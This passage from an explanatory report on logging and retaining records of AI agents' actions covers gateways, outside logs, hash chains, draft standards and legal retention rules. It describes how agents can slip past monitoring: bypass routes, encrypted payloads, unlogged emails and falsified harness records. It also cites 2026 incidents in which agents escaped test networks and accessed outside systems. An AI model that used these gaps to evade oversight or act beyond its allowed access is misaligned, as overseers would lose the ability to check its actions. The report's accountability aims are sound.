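5. The gateway encrypts the request again and forwards it.
6. When the relay answers, the gateway records the result and passes the answer to the agent.

The gateway should write the entry before it forwards the request. If it crashes in between, the log may list a request that was never sent, which is better than having no entry for a request that was. The operator also has to decide whether a gateway that can't write to its log should stop all traffic, which interrupts the agents' work, or let requests through without a record.

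Recording each tool call before it runs need not add much delay. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a tool that checks and records calls this way, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so a user would hardly notice. Nian and colleagues built Aegis themselves, and they acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen the evidence.

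### Where the gateway fails

Some applications reject the operator's certificate, and for those the gateway records little more than which server the agent contacted, when, and how much data passed. An agent can also encrypt a file before sending it, in which case the gateway would record the transfer but not the file's contents. Hugging Face similarly recovered some payloads that it could not read.

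Traffic can also bypass the gateway, such as through an internal service that has its own connection to other machines. OpenAI's agents used the company's package server this way, so an operator needs to log every such exception as carefully as the main route. Operators can close the other routes, at least in a test. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents in an isolated network whose only exit was a logging proxy, a kind of gateway, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. Each run lasted at most seven minutes and involved an ordinary programming task, so the result doesn't show that the isolation would hold against an agent that spent days looking for a way out.

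A gateway also records nothing that happens between requests, such as work the agent's software does in memory. It doesn't record work that a relay does later, either. If the agent asks a relay to fetch a page every hour, the gateway logs the instruction but none of the visits.

The agent's operator, rather than the agent, writes the gateway's log, so an outside investigator still has to trust the operator. Zhao recommends that a separate team run the gateway, but this doesn't help if the whole company is under suspicion. For the log of model traffic, the model provider can be a better check. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from those 84 runs, and every copy matched their own log exactly. Such a comparison could expose an operator that had altered its log, as long as the provider still had its copies.

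### Recording work on the agent's machine

An operator can also record local work, as Dai and colleagues did. Their log recorded everything that passed between the model and the harness (the software that runs the agent and calls its tools), every program the harness started, and every file that changed. A process outside the harness wrote the log, and the harness could not access it.

The log did not include ordinary file reads, so it could show that an agent had started a program but not which files the program read. An operator that also wants the file names can add the operating system's audit rules for the folders that matter. The operator should send the entries to another machine immediately, because an agent that gains full control of its own machine could otherwise delete them.

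No log of files and programs can capture a password lookup in a program's memory, but an operator can prevent the lookup by having the gateway hold the password and add it to approved requests. The agent then never has the password, and the gateway logs each use. NordLayer's engineer could have given the coding assistant access to GitLab this way, without a configuration file full of unrelated credentials. The drawback is that the gateway becomes a more valuable target because it holds every password.

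### "Complete by construction"

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a design of this kind and makes the stronger claim that its audit records are "complete by construction". A central component decides whether an agent may take each proposed action. Controls on the network, identities, devices and data carry out the decision, and each reports whether it did so. The audit record contains the decision, these reports, the policy clauses that applied and the chain of people and agents who delegated the task.

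The component that makes each decision also records it, so unlike with ordinary logs, a programmer can't leave a decision unrecorded by forgetting to add a logging instruction. But if an action never reaches the component, there is no decision to record. Tallam places checkpoints at seven stages of the agent's work, from forming a plan to writing the audit record, and claims that they cover every "observable" point. The agent's own software has to provide these checkpoints.

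Suppose a hospital's agent asks to run a program, the component approves it, and the program opens 1,000 patient files. The system has made one decision and written one record, so its log is complete by the standard of one record per decision. But the 1,000 reads have no individual records unless the controls on data also check each file.

The share of the agent's actions in the record is c × r, where c is the share that cross a recording point and r is the share of those that the system records. Tallam's construction can raise r to 1, but if one action in five takes another route, the record still covers only 80%. To raise c, the hospital has to close the other routes, for example by making its patient database reject any request without a credential that the central component issued for that request alone. The claim of completeness would then be much stronger for the database, but not for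 copies of the data elsewhere.

Tallam also argues that an auditor with only some of the records can still set a reliable limit on what the agent did. In a test on 1,000 synthetic workflows, the reconstruction never left out an action. But synthetic workflows can't show how often real agents act outside the checkpoints, and the auditor's limit could exclude those actions. Tallam says the guarantees are argued rather than formally proved, and leaves testing the full system to future work.

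In the design, each record carries identifiers for related records, such as those of the agent that delegated the task. If a related record is missing, an auditor could tell that it should exist, rather than assume that nothing happened.

### Measuring coverage and fidelity

Operators need a way to compare logs, and Nian and colleagues define two measures that they can use together. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions about which the log contains anything at all:

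action coverage rate = relevant actions with at least one recorded detail ÷ all relevant actions

For each action that the log covers, the investigator lists the details needed to reconstruct it and works out what fraction of them the log contains. Record fidelity is the average of those fractions.

The storage example had 44 actions: one listing, 40 reads, one file written on the laptop, one message sent through a relay and one changed setting. Suppose an investigator needs four details about each action: the time, the exact item or destination, the result, and which agent run was responsible. The table applies both measures to several possible logs and assumes file-level logging includes the listing.

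| Log | Actions covered | Action coverage rate | Record fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's default log | 1 | 2% | 75% |
| The client's log with file-level logging | 42 | 95% | 75% |
| The same, with a separate label for each agent run | 42 | 95% | 100% |
| The consultant's gateway, unable to decrypt | 43 | 98% | 50% |
| The consultant's gateway, able to decrypt | 43 | 98% | 100% |
| The decrypting gateway, plus a log of file changes on the laptop | 44 | 100% | 100% |

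The client's entries score 75% without labels because they identify the consultant rather than the agent run. The gateway that can't decrypt has the lowest fidelity in the table but 98% coverage, because a single entry can count as covering many actions. For example, one entry for a connection that carried all 40 reads covers all of them, even though it lists none of the files.

Fidelity alone is just as misleading. If the client's default log named the agent run, its fidelity would be 100% even though it omitted 43 of the 44 actions.

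The coverage rate also depends on which actions count as relevant, and Nian and colleagues leave that choice to each organisation. If the client decided that reads and listings were not relevant, only three actions would remain, and its default log's coverage would rise from 2% to 33% with no new entries. A company that publishes a coverage rate should therefore also publish its list of relevant actions.

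Nian and colleagues did not measure either quantity in existing systems. They report 617 security findings from an automated scan of six open-source agent projects, 64% of which concern tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They argue that projects with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to keep trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan did not measure missing log entries. Such counts also need checking, because when they scanned OpenClaw with a later version of the same tool, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 raw findings as probable false alarms.

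Dai and colleagues came closer to measuring real records by comparing 365 unaltered agent records with their outside log. They found that 33 of the records (9%) would mislead a reader. Nearly all of these came from one harness, SWE-agent, so the 9% depends heavily on which harnesses they chose.

In an incident, nobody knows the total number of actions, so nobody can calculate the coverage rate. An organisation can estimate it in advance by having an agent run a fixed script of known actions and counting how many appear in the log. The script should include difficult cases, such as a read through a relay and a program that opens many files.

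### Why a tamper-evident log can be incomplete

Many proposals for agent logs rely on a hash chain. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody edits the fifth entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the sixth.

Hash chains are good at exposing tampering with logs. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes 500 attempts to change, delete, reorder or forge entries in short logs. The chain used a secret key that the attacker didn't have, and it exposed all 500 attempts.

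A hash chain gives weaker protection against an administrator who controls both the log and the program that checks it. According to *BioFirewall* (2026), such an administrator can rewrite the entries and recalculate the chain. Deleting the latest entries is even easier, because the first 80 entries of a 100-entry chain are themselves a valid chain. To expose either change, the administrator's organisation would have to regularly give an outside party the latest hash and entry count.

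Even then, the chain can't reveal an action that the agent's software never recorded. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to the records of aider, a coding agent, and making aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain's check because nobody had changed them after aider wrote them. The log kept outside the harness showed that all 28 were false.

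The researchers caused those errors deliberately, but they also found omissions they had not planned. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call. It recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. SWE-agent left rejected replies out of the record in 19 of its 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and a hash chain would have verified the record of every one of those runs.

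The researchers found the errors by comparing the two logs in both directions. Anything only in the outside log had been omitted from the harness's record, and anything only in the record had been added or changed. In a stricter test, with the comparison rules fixed before the runs, the method found 64 of 66 planted alterations, and its check for added or changed text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Careful reading is a poor substitute for this comparison. Claude Sonnet 5, given only the records and some test results, noticed 49% of the alterations in an earlier set.

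An outside log can also contain false information. In another experiment, the researchers changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log of model traffic, so that log recorded a pass. The log of programs exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because it had stored the test program's exit code. An operator therefore needs records of both what the model was told and what the machine did.

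Dai and colleagues used a language model to review the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A model from another vendor reached the same overall conclusion. An organisation that adopts one of these frameworks will probably need to add an outside log itself.

### Identifiers that travel with a request

In the relay example, about 21 requests in the website's log matched the time of the agent's request. If the agent's request had carried a unique identifier, and the relay had passed it on, the investigator could have found the request immediately. The operator would store the same identifier in the transcript and the gateway's log.

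An agent identifier names the agent or the run, so a counterparty can tell the agent's reads from those of the person whose account it uses. An action identifier connects the log entries about a single action. In Zhao's teaching example, an agent's signed log contains three emails in a month, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, or a person may have used the account. A gateway record of which program sent each email could have settled the question.

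A digital signature makes it harder for an agent to give a false identifier. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, lets the sender sign chosen parts of a web request with a secret key, and the counterparty can check the signature with the matching public key. If the gateway holds the secret key, the agent can't sign as somebody else or take the key with it.

Identifiers work best when operators want their agents to be recognised. An agent that logs in with a person's password will appear as that person, and a relay may remove the identifier along with the agent's address. Some websites might also block agents that identify themselves, which would give operators a reason to omit the identifier. A counterparty should therefore use identifiers to improve its records, but not assume that a request without one came from a human.

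### Receipts signed by the counterparty

A counterparty could also give the agent a signed receipt. When the consultant's agent downloads a file, the client's server would return the file with a receipt listing the account, the file's name, the time, and hashes of the request and the response. The server would sign the receipt and keep a copy, and the consultant's gateway would store the original.

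Neither side could then easily change its account without the other. The consultant couldn't alter the receipt without invalidating the client's signature. If the client lost its log, the consultant would still have evidence that the client had signed. The gateway should store the receipt before the agent can discard it, and the server could number the receipts for each account so that a missing one would leave a visible gap.

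A receipt has much the same limits as the server's log. If a relay downloads the file, the receipt goes to the relay and names the relay's account. If the relay answers from a stored copy, the client's server issues no receipt.

### The draft formats

Several people have submitted draft proposals for agent records to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless somebody replaces it.

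*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format in which every entry has a timestamp, an agent identifier, a session identifier, the type of action, its outcome and the hash of the previous entry. The agent can also sign its entries. Size and speed are not serious obstacles, judging by the estimates in the paper's first version, dated March 29. An agent writing 10,000 entries a day would produce between 3.6 and 7.2 gigabytes a year, and hashing and signing would take about two milliseconds per entry.

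A common format would make it much easier to compare agents from different companies. But in this format the agent's side writes and signs the records, so it would not have exposed the 14 replies that aider left out. Sharif recommends storing a hash of each finished session in a separate system to protect against later changes. If a crash interrupts the log, the agent must add an entry about the gap when it resumes, but this rule doesn't help if an agent deliberately skips an entry.

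Sharif's draft has no official standing. The IETF's page listed the first version as an individual submission that no part of the organisation had adopted. The second version, which Sharif published on August 19, expires on February 19, 2027. Its summary still gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's logging duty for high-risk AI systems, although the EU had by then postponed it to December 2027 at the earliest.

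In the draft *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), the organisation that runs the log signs each entry, so the agent can't forge entries without that organisation's key. The agent could still avoid being logged by acting where the organisation can't see it. A draft audit architecture on the IETF site has several parties create their own records and pass along shared information that links those records. This is closer to what an investigator needs when an agent works across several companies, but it depends on all of them taking part.

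A standard can also omit an important detail. Zhao points to another IETF draft, on identities for AI agents, whose minimum audit fields include the action requested but not details such as an email's recipient. A log that met this minimum could record every email without showing who received it.

### Privacy, and logs as a target

Complete logs of agents' actions would contain a lot of personal data. A gateway that stores whole requests collects passwords, medical details and private messages in one place, where an attacker or a curious employee could find them. Even a list of file names can reveal who is a patient at a clinic. Nian and colleagues accept that detailed audit records can conflict with the GDPR's requirement to collect no more data than necessary. They suggest selective recording, redaction and hashes, but don't work out how much each would hinder an investigation.

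With selective recording, the operator keeps a few chosen fields and discards the rest. It might keep the time, agent run, file name and size of each transfer, and always remove passwords. This protection requires the fewest resources, but the operator has to predict which details an investigator will want. Nian and colleagues prove that if checking a rule requires a field missing from every entry, no number of entries can establish whether the agent followed the rule. For example, a log without email recipients can never show that an agent wrote only to approved addresses.

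Hashes keep more of the evidence. If the consultant's gateway stores only a hash of the summary the agent sent, and the client later finds the summary on a website, the client can hash that copy. A match would be strong evidence that the agent sent exactly this text. But nobody can recover the summary from the hash, and the hashes would not match if the website had changed a single comma.

Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit records, which store only a hash of the instructions sent to each tool. For one of the 40 reads, the record might therefore show that the agent used its file-reading tool, but not which file it opened. An investigator could still identify the file by putting each of the 500 file names in the bucket into the format the tool uses, hashing the result, and comparing it with the recorded hash.

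An attacker can use the same method. There are only a billion nine-digit patient numbers, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them quickly, so a plain hash of a patient number gives little privacy. Adding a secret key to the hash prevents this guessing, but then only somebody with the key can check for a match. If the operator loses the key or refuses to use it, an outside investigator can't use the hashes.

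Sharif allows operators to keep the raw data in a separate system with tighter access, linked to the audit record by an identifier. An operator could encrypt that data and require two people to approve each use of it, while letting a larger group search the audit records. The operator should also keep both systems on separate accounts that the agents can't reach. Getting approval takes time, so the operator should decide in advance who can approve emergency access.

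## How long logs should be kept, and by whom

A gateway that records every request is of little use if its operator deletes the log after a month. Several existing rules in product safety, government security, card payments and securities trading set minimum periods for keeping logs, but nobody wrote them to help reconstruct what an agent did on someone else's system.

### Four existing duties

The EU's AI Act sets out its logging duties in three articles. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically, including events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system in use (European Commission, *Article 12*). It lists what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. For other high-risk systems, the provider (the company that develops the system) has to work out which events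 are relevant. A provider could log an agent's recommendations but not each file the agent opened, and Article 12 has no list of events for checking whether that is enough.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to keep the logs. The minimum is six months, according to *Obligations on providers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Article 26(6) puts a matching duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer's duty covers only logs under its control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

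These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set a start date of December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

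The same regulation gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, five years from an infringement to impose a fine on a company it supervises. A company that deleted its logs after the six-month minimum could therefore be investigated four years after most of the evidence was gone.

US federal agencies used to have to keep logs for much longer. A 2021 White House memorandum, M-21-31, required 30 months, according to *M-26-14*, a paper from Splunk, which sells log software. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that a government audit office found that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the memorandum's deadline.

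*Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) rescinded that memorandum on May 22, 2026. The replacement, M-26-14, requires agencies to keep their logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The logs must identify items that were accessed, changed or destroyed, so reads are covered. The requirement includes systems that contractors run for an agency but excludes national security systems and some defence and intelligence systems.

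CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* (2026) reports that at least one analyst feared the change would do harm. But most agencies don't keep logs for 30 months, so a one-year period that they actually follow would be better. It would also have covered every notification delay reported in the 2026 incidents.

A more immediate problem is the transition. The deadlines in M-26-14 depend on technical guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which published it on August 20, according to Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*. Agencies therefore have until November 18, 2026 to submit a logging plan, and until December 18 to reach the lowest level of compliance, which requires only six months of retention. The old 30-month period lapsed on May 22, nearly seven months before the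 first deadline for meeting a new one. On June 17, during that gap, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website. (The department may have kept its logs anyway, and other rules on federal records still applied.)

The memorandum is also inconsistent about how long logs must stay searchable. Its baseline is six months, but the "Advanced" level, which agencies must reach by July 6, 2027, requires only three. At that level, an agency must inventory at least 90% of its equipment and software and have logs for at least 90% of the inventory, so it could have logs for as little as 81% of the total. Test copies of websites, which agents reached in several of the 2026 cases, are easy to leave out of an inventory.

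The payment card industry's rules are contractual, but they are stricter about logging reads. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires companies that handle card data to log all individual user access to it. Each entry must include the user, the time, the result, the origin of the event and the data affected. Companies must keep the logs for 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available, because intrusions often go unnoticed for a long time.

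The standard also requires companies to log any stopping or pausing of their audit logs and to respond when logging fails. To report that a read did not happen, an investigator needs this evidence that the log was working. It is less clear how the rule on "individual user access" applies to an agent with its own service account, but the standard's stated objective, to capture all activities affecting card data, suggests that a company should log the agent too.

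Financial firms keep some records for far longer. US Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 17a-4 requires brokers and dealers to keep some records for six years and others for three, and both kinds must be easily accessible for the first two years (Code of Federal Regulations, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, 2012). The rule covers business records such as ledgers and correspondence. If a broker's agent emails a client, the firm has to keep the email, but if the agent reads 1,000 client files and writes nothing, the rule doesn't require a record of the reads. Since 2023, firms that store records electronically have been able to comply by keeping an audit trail of changes and deletions, which doesn't cover reads either.

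| Duty | Who keeps the logs or records | Minimum period | Are reads covered? | Is work on the agent's own machine covered? | Are outside services covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Six months | If relevant to risk or monitoring | If relevant to risk or monitoring | No |
| US memorandum M-26-14 | Most federal agencies | Six months searchable, one year retrievable | Yes | Only on an agency's systems | Only those that run systems for an agency |
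| Card industry standard | Companies that handle card data | 12 months | Yes, for card data | Only on machines within the standard's scope | Only those that handle card data |
| Rule 17a-4 | Brokers and dealers | Three or six years | No | Only if it produces a business record | No |

### Agents that fall between the duties

In the storage example, none of these duties would require anybody to log the agent's 40 reads unless the client was a federal agency or the files contained card data. The consultant's agent summarises documents, which is not a high-risk use under the AI Act. Using the same agent to rank job applicants in Europe would be high-risk, and the logging duty would apply from December 2027. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, in its marked-up copy of the text, that the Act also exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal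 purposes. Somebody who runs an assistant such as OpenClaw at home therefore has no duty to keep its logs.

The omission of internal tests is more serious, because several of the worst incidents of 2026 began with them. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, apart from "testing in real world conditions". This exception may not cover an evaluation that a company meant to confine to its own network. A lawyer could argue that the evaluation became a real-world test when the agents reached Hugging Face, but by then the company would already have decided what to log.

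A separate part of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, usually within 15 days and within two days for the most severe. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Commission had received such a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. This duty can cover incidents that the logging articles do not. However, a company that kept no logs would have little to report, because it can report only what it has found.

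US state laws on advanced AI take a similar approach. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York's law also focuses on safety plans and incident reports. Neither sets a retention period for logs of an agent's individual actions. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not even cover the wiki and Hugging Face events. He wants legislators to expand them.

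Counterparties often have no duty to keep logs. A volunteer-run wiki or a disposable mailbox service usually breaks none of the rules in the table by keeping no access logs. CISA encourages organisations outside the federal government to use its guidance as a benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*. But the guidance is aimed at operators of critical infrastructure and other public bodies, so a two-person relay service is unlikely to read it.

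### Freezing a log after a warning

Many logs still exist when somebody first suspects an agent, and the law has several ways to stop their owners from deleting them. In US civil cases, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant records once it expects a lawsuit. Its lawyers issue a litigation hold, which tells staff to keep those records and usually to turn off automatic deletion. If the party destroys electronic records and the court finds that it did so to deprive the other side of them, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that destroyed them.

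A litigation hold mainly binds companies that expect to be in court. The client in the storage example could ask the relay service in writing to save its logs, but a relay service that nobody plans to sue can generally ignore the request until it receives a subpoena or court order.

US authorities can act faster when a communications or storage provider holds the records. Under the Stored Communications Act, a government agency can require the provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90. The agency doesn't need a court order until it wants to see the contents. A foreign government can ask for similar help through the Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty that both the US and Australia have joined. Private victims can't make these requests, and it may be unclear whether an unusual relay, such as a website scanner, counts as a communications provider.

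The EU's 2026 regulation gives the AI Office a comparable power to order AI companies to retain any data and documents the Office considers necessary to check compliance. The power covers AI built into very large online platforms and search engines and, with some exceptions, AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office could use it to preserve an AI company's transcripts, but not the logs of a hospital whose systems the company's agents had entered.

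These powers help only if somebody knows which logs to save, so an early warning can help more than a longer retention period. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had documented the access internally by August 12, when the portal's log entries were 54 days old. If it had told Services Australia that day, a log kept for only 60 days would still have held the entries for another six days. The agency read OpenAI's email 30 days later, on September 11.

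Services Australia could have gained the same 30 days by extending a 60-day retention period to 90, but only if it had done so before the relevant entries expired. Every other organisation that an agent might visit would have to do the same, because nobody knows in advance whose logs will matter. They would all need 50% more log storage, whereas an early warning would have taken one email from OpenAI. But even a warning on August 12 would have been too late for a 30-day log, which would have lost the entries more than three weeks earlier.

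The warning also has to reach whoever holds the logs. A confidential report to the AI Office does not save a counterparty's log unless the office passes the warning on. The operator can send the counterparty a much shorter notice with the system's name, the dates, any network addresses or account names the agent used, and a request to stop deleting logs. The operator should send relays the same notice, even if the agent did them no harm.

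### The case against keeping more

Logs of agents' actions often contain personal data, which the GDPR allows an organisation to keep in identifiable form only for as long as its stated purpose requires. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so an organisation that chooses 12 months has to be able to explain why six would not be enough. The possibility that an agent might one day misbehave is a weak reason for keeping every visitor's address.

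Security can still be a legitimate reason to keep some logs. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU Court of Justice held that a website operator's interest in keeping its site working could justify storing visitors' network addresses without their consent. The Court didn't approve any particular retention period, and an operator's interest has to outweigh the visitors' rights.

The Court has been much stricter about laws that force communications providers to keep data on everybody. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU directive that required providers to store data about calls and messages for between six months and two years. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it ruled that countries could not require general and indiscriminate retention of such data to fight crime. In *SpaceNet* (2022), it rejected a German law even though the required periods were shorter, at ten weeks for most traffic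 data and four weeks for location data.

The Court has made exceptions, allowing general retention for a limited time when a country faces a serious threat to national security. It has also accepted targeted retention and orders to freeze existing data, and in 2024 it allowed countries to require retention of network addresses under conditions that prevent detailed profiles of people's lives. These cases concern communications providers, so they don't directly limit how long a hospital keeps its own file logs. But a law that made every messaging service and relay keep a year of connection records, in case an agent had used it, would look much like the laws the Court rejected.

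Retention orders can also cover the data of people with no connection to a dispute. In May 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to save ChatGPT outputs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the obligation to keep saving new data ended that September. A similar order after an agent incident could preserve important evidence along with the private conversations of millions of people.

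Small services would find a long retention period hardest to meet. A notification service that deletes messages after 12 hours would need about 730 times as much storage to keep them for a year at the same volume. Its owners would also have to secure the archive and answer requests for access to it. Some small services would close, and agents could move to services in other countries.

### Three ways to keep less

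An organisation can keep full log entries for a short time and a reduced version after that. The hospital group whose logs of patient files and agents' reads came to 51 gigabytes a month would need 612 gigabytes to keep full entries for a year. If it cut each entry from 1,500 bytes to 150 after a month, it would need only about 107 gigabytes. The reduced entries could contain just the time, the agent run, the file, the result and the number of bytes.

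This keeps most of what an investigator needs to list the files an agent read. It saves storage space more than it protects privacy, because the file names stay in the log.

A second approach is to keep agents' log entries for longer and delete people's on the usual schedule. This fits the GDPR better, since an organisation can give a specific reason for the extra months. It protects privacy less than it seems to, because an agent that answers an employee's email leaves a detailed record of the employee's work. It also fails whenever the log's owner can't tell which entries are an agent's.

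Placing the main duty to keep logs on the agent's operator avoids the recognition problem and most of the burden on small services. The operator knows which programs are its agents and can record their requests at a gateway. Such a law would cover a company's own software rather than everybody's communications, so it is probably easier to reconcile with the Court's rulings. The company that chose to run the agents would also pay for the logging.

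But a duty to keep records would not by itself require an operator to show them to anyone. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms for the outside review of the Hugging Face attack had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared the review to a plane-crash inquiry in which the wreckage had been destroyed and investigators had a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. A regulator or court would therefore need the power to demand the operator's logs, and the counterparty would need to keep some records to check them against. The duty would do nothing about a criminal who runs an agent on a stolen server, as in the OALABS case.

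### Comparing three rules with the 2026 delays

Legislators could require six months for all logs, 12 months for entries that belong to identified agents, or a period based on how long discovery has taken in past incidents. The last of these can be written as:

retention period = longest measured delay + time needed to act

Services Australia read OpenAI's email 84 days after the access and contacted the company 11 days later. A rule based on that case alone would require keeping logs for 95 days. The table applies the three rules to five cases and assumes that each counterparty recorded the actions. The age in the last row runs to September 26, when outside researchers were searching for traces, because public accounts don't say when the scanned organisations learned of the activity.

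| Case | Age of the entries when somebody could act | Six months for all | 12 months for identified agents | 95 days, from the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | About two weeks at most | Kept | No known agent label | Kept |
| Medicare portal | 84 days | Kept | No known agent label | Kept |
| US Department of Education | 100 days | Kept | About 5% had a possible label | Deleted |
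| New South Wales bushfire data | 93 to 122 days | Kept | No known agent label | Kept only if the access was on or after June 28 |
| Earliest well-documented public scans, March 6 | 204 days | Deleted | No known agent label | Deleted |

Keeping logs for six months would have covered every case in which an organisation discovered the activity itself or received a warning, with about two months to spare in the slowest case, but it would not have covered the scans from early March. There is weaker evidence that agents used the same scanning service in November 2025, and those log entries would have been at least 300 days old by late September.

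The 12-month rule covers the longest period, but it would have preserved almost nothing at the counterparties, because they had no reliable way to tell that the visitor was an agent. Even at the Department of Education, the possible label was a tag that any sender could have typed. The rule works much better at an operator. A company that gave each agent run its own identity and kept the records for a year would still have had its March records, and probably those from November.

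A retention period based on measured delays can quickly become too short, as the 2026 cases show, even though this approach sounds the most scientific. The 95-day period would have been too short within two weeks, when the Department of Education learned of requests that were 100 days old. Adding 11 days to that delay gives 111, which might not have been enough for New South Wales. Adding 11 to the longest possible New South Wales delay gives 133, which is still far too short to cover the scans in March.

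Some of this is expected with so few cases. If past and future delays come from the same distribution, the chance that the next one will exceed the longest of n past delays is 1/(n + 1). With four past cases, that chance is 20%. A regulator would need 19 past cases to bring it down to 5%.

The real chance is probably higher. OpenAI is still searching for old incidents, so each June case it finds later will have a longer delay than the last. The incidents that take longest to discover are also the most likely never to be discovered, because the logs have gone, and those incidents have no measured delay. Measured delays can therefore justify keeping logs longer, but they are a poor reason to shorten a retention period.

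These cases favour placing the 12-month retention duty on operators, setting a six-month minimum for organisations that hold sensitive data, and requiring early warnings to counterparties. Small relays could be required only to preserve whatever logs they hold when they receive a valid notice. Five cases, at least four of which involved one company's agents, are weak evidence for an exact number of months. The case for early warnings is stronger, because a warning helps with any log that still exists.

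### What no retention period can recover

Retention affects only survival, one of the five conditions for recovering an action from outside. If the client in the storage example never logged the 40 reads, keeping its log for ten years would not recover them. Longer retention also cannot recover the summary on the consultant's laptop, which no counterparty could have logged, or packets that a router left out of its sample.

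Keeping logs longer also doesn't help investigators identify an agent behind a relay that stores no connection records. If the relay's operator has the records but refuses to share them, longer retention gives investigators more time to get a court order, but a court still has to grant it. OpenAI couldn't learn from its agents' transcripts whose 53 images had leaked, however long it kept them.
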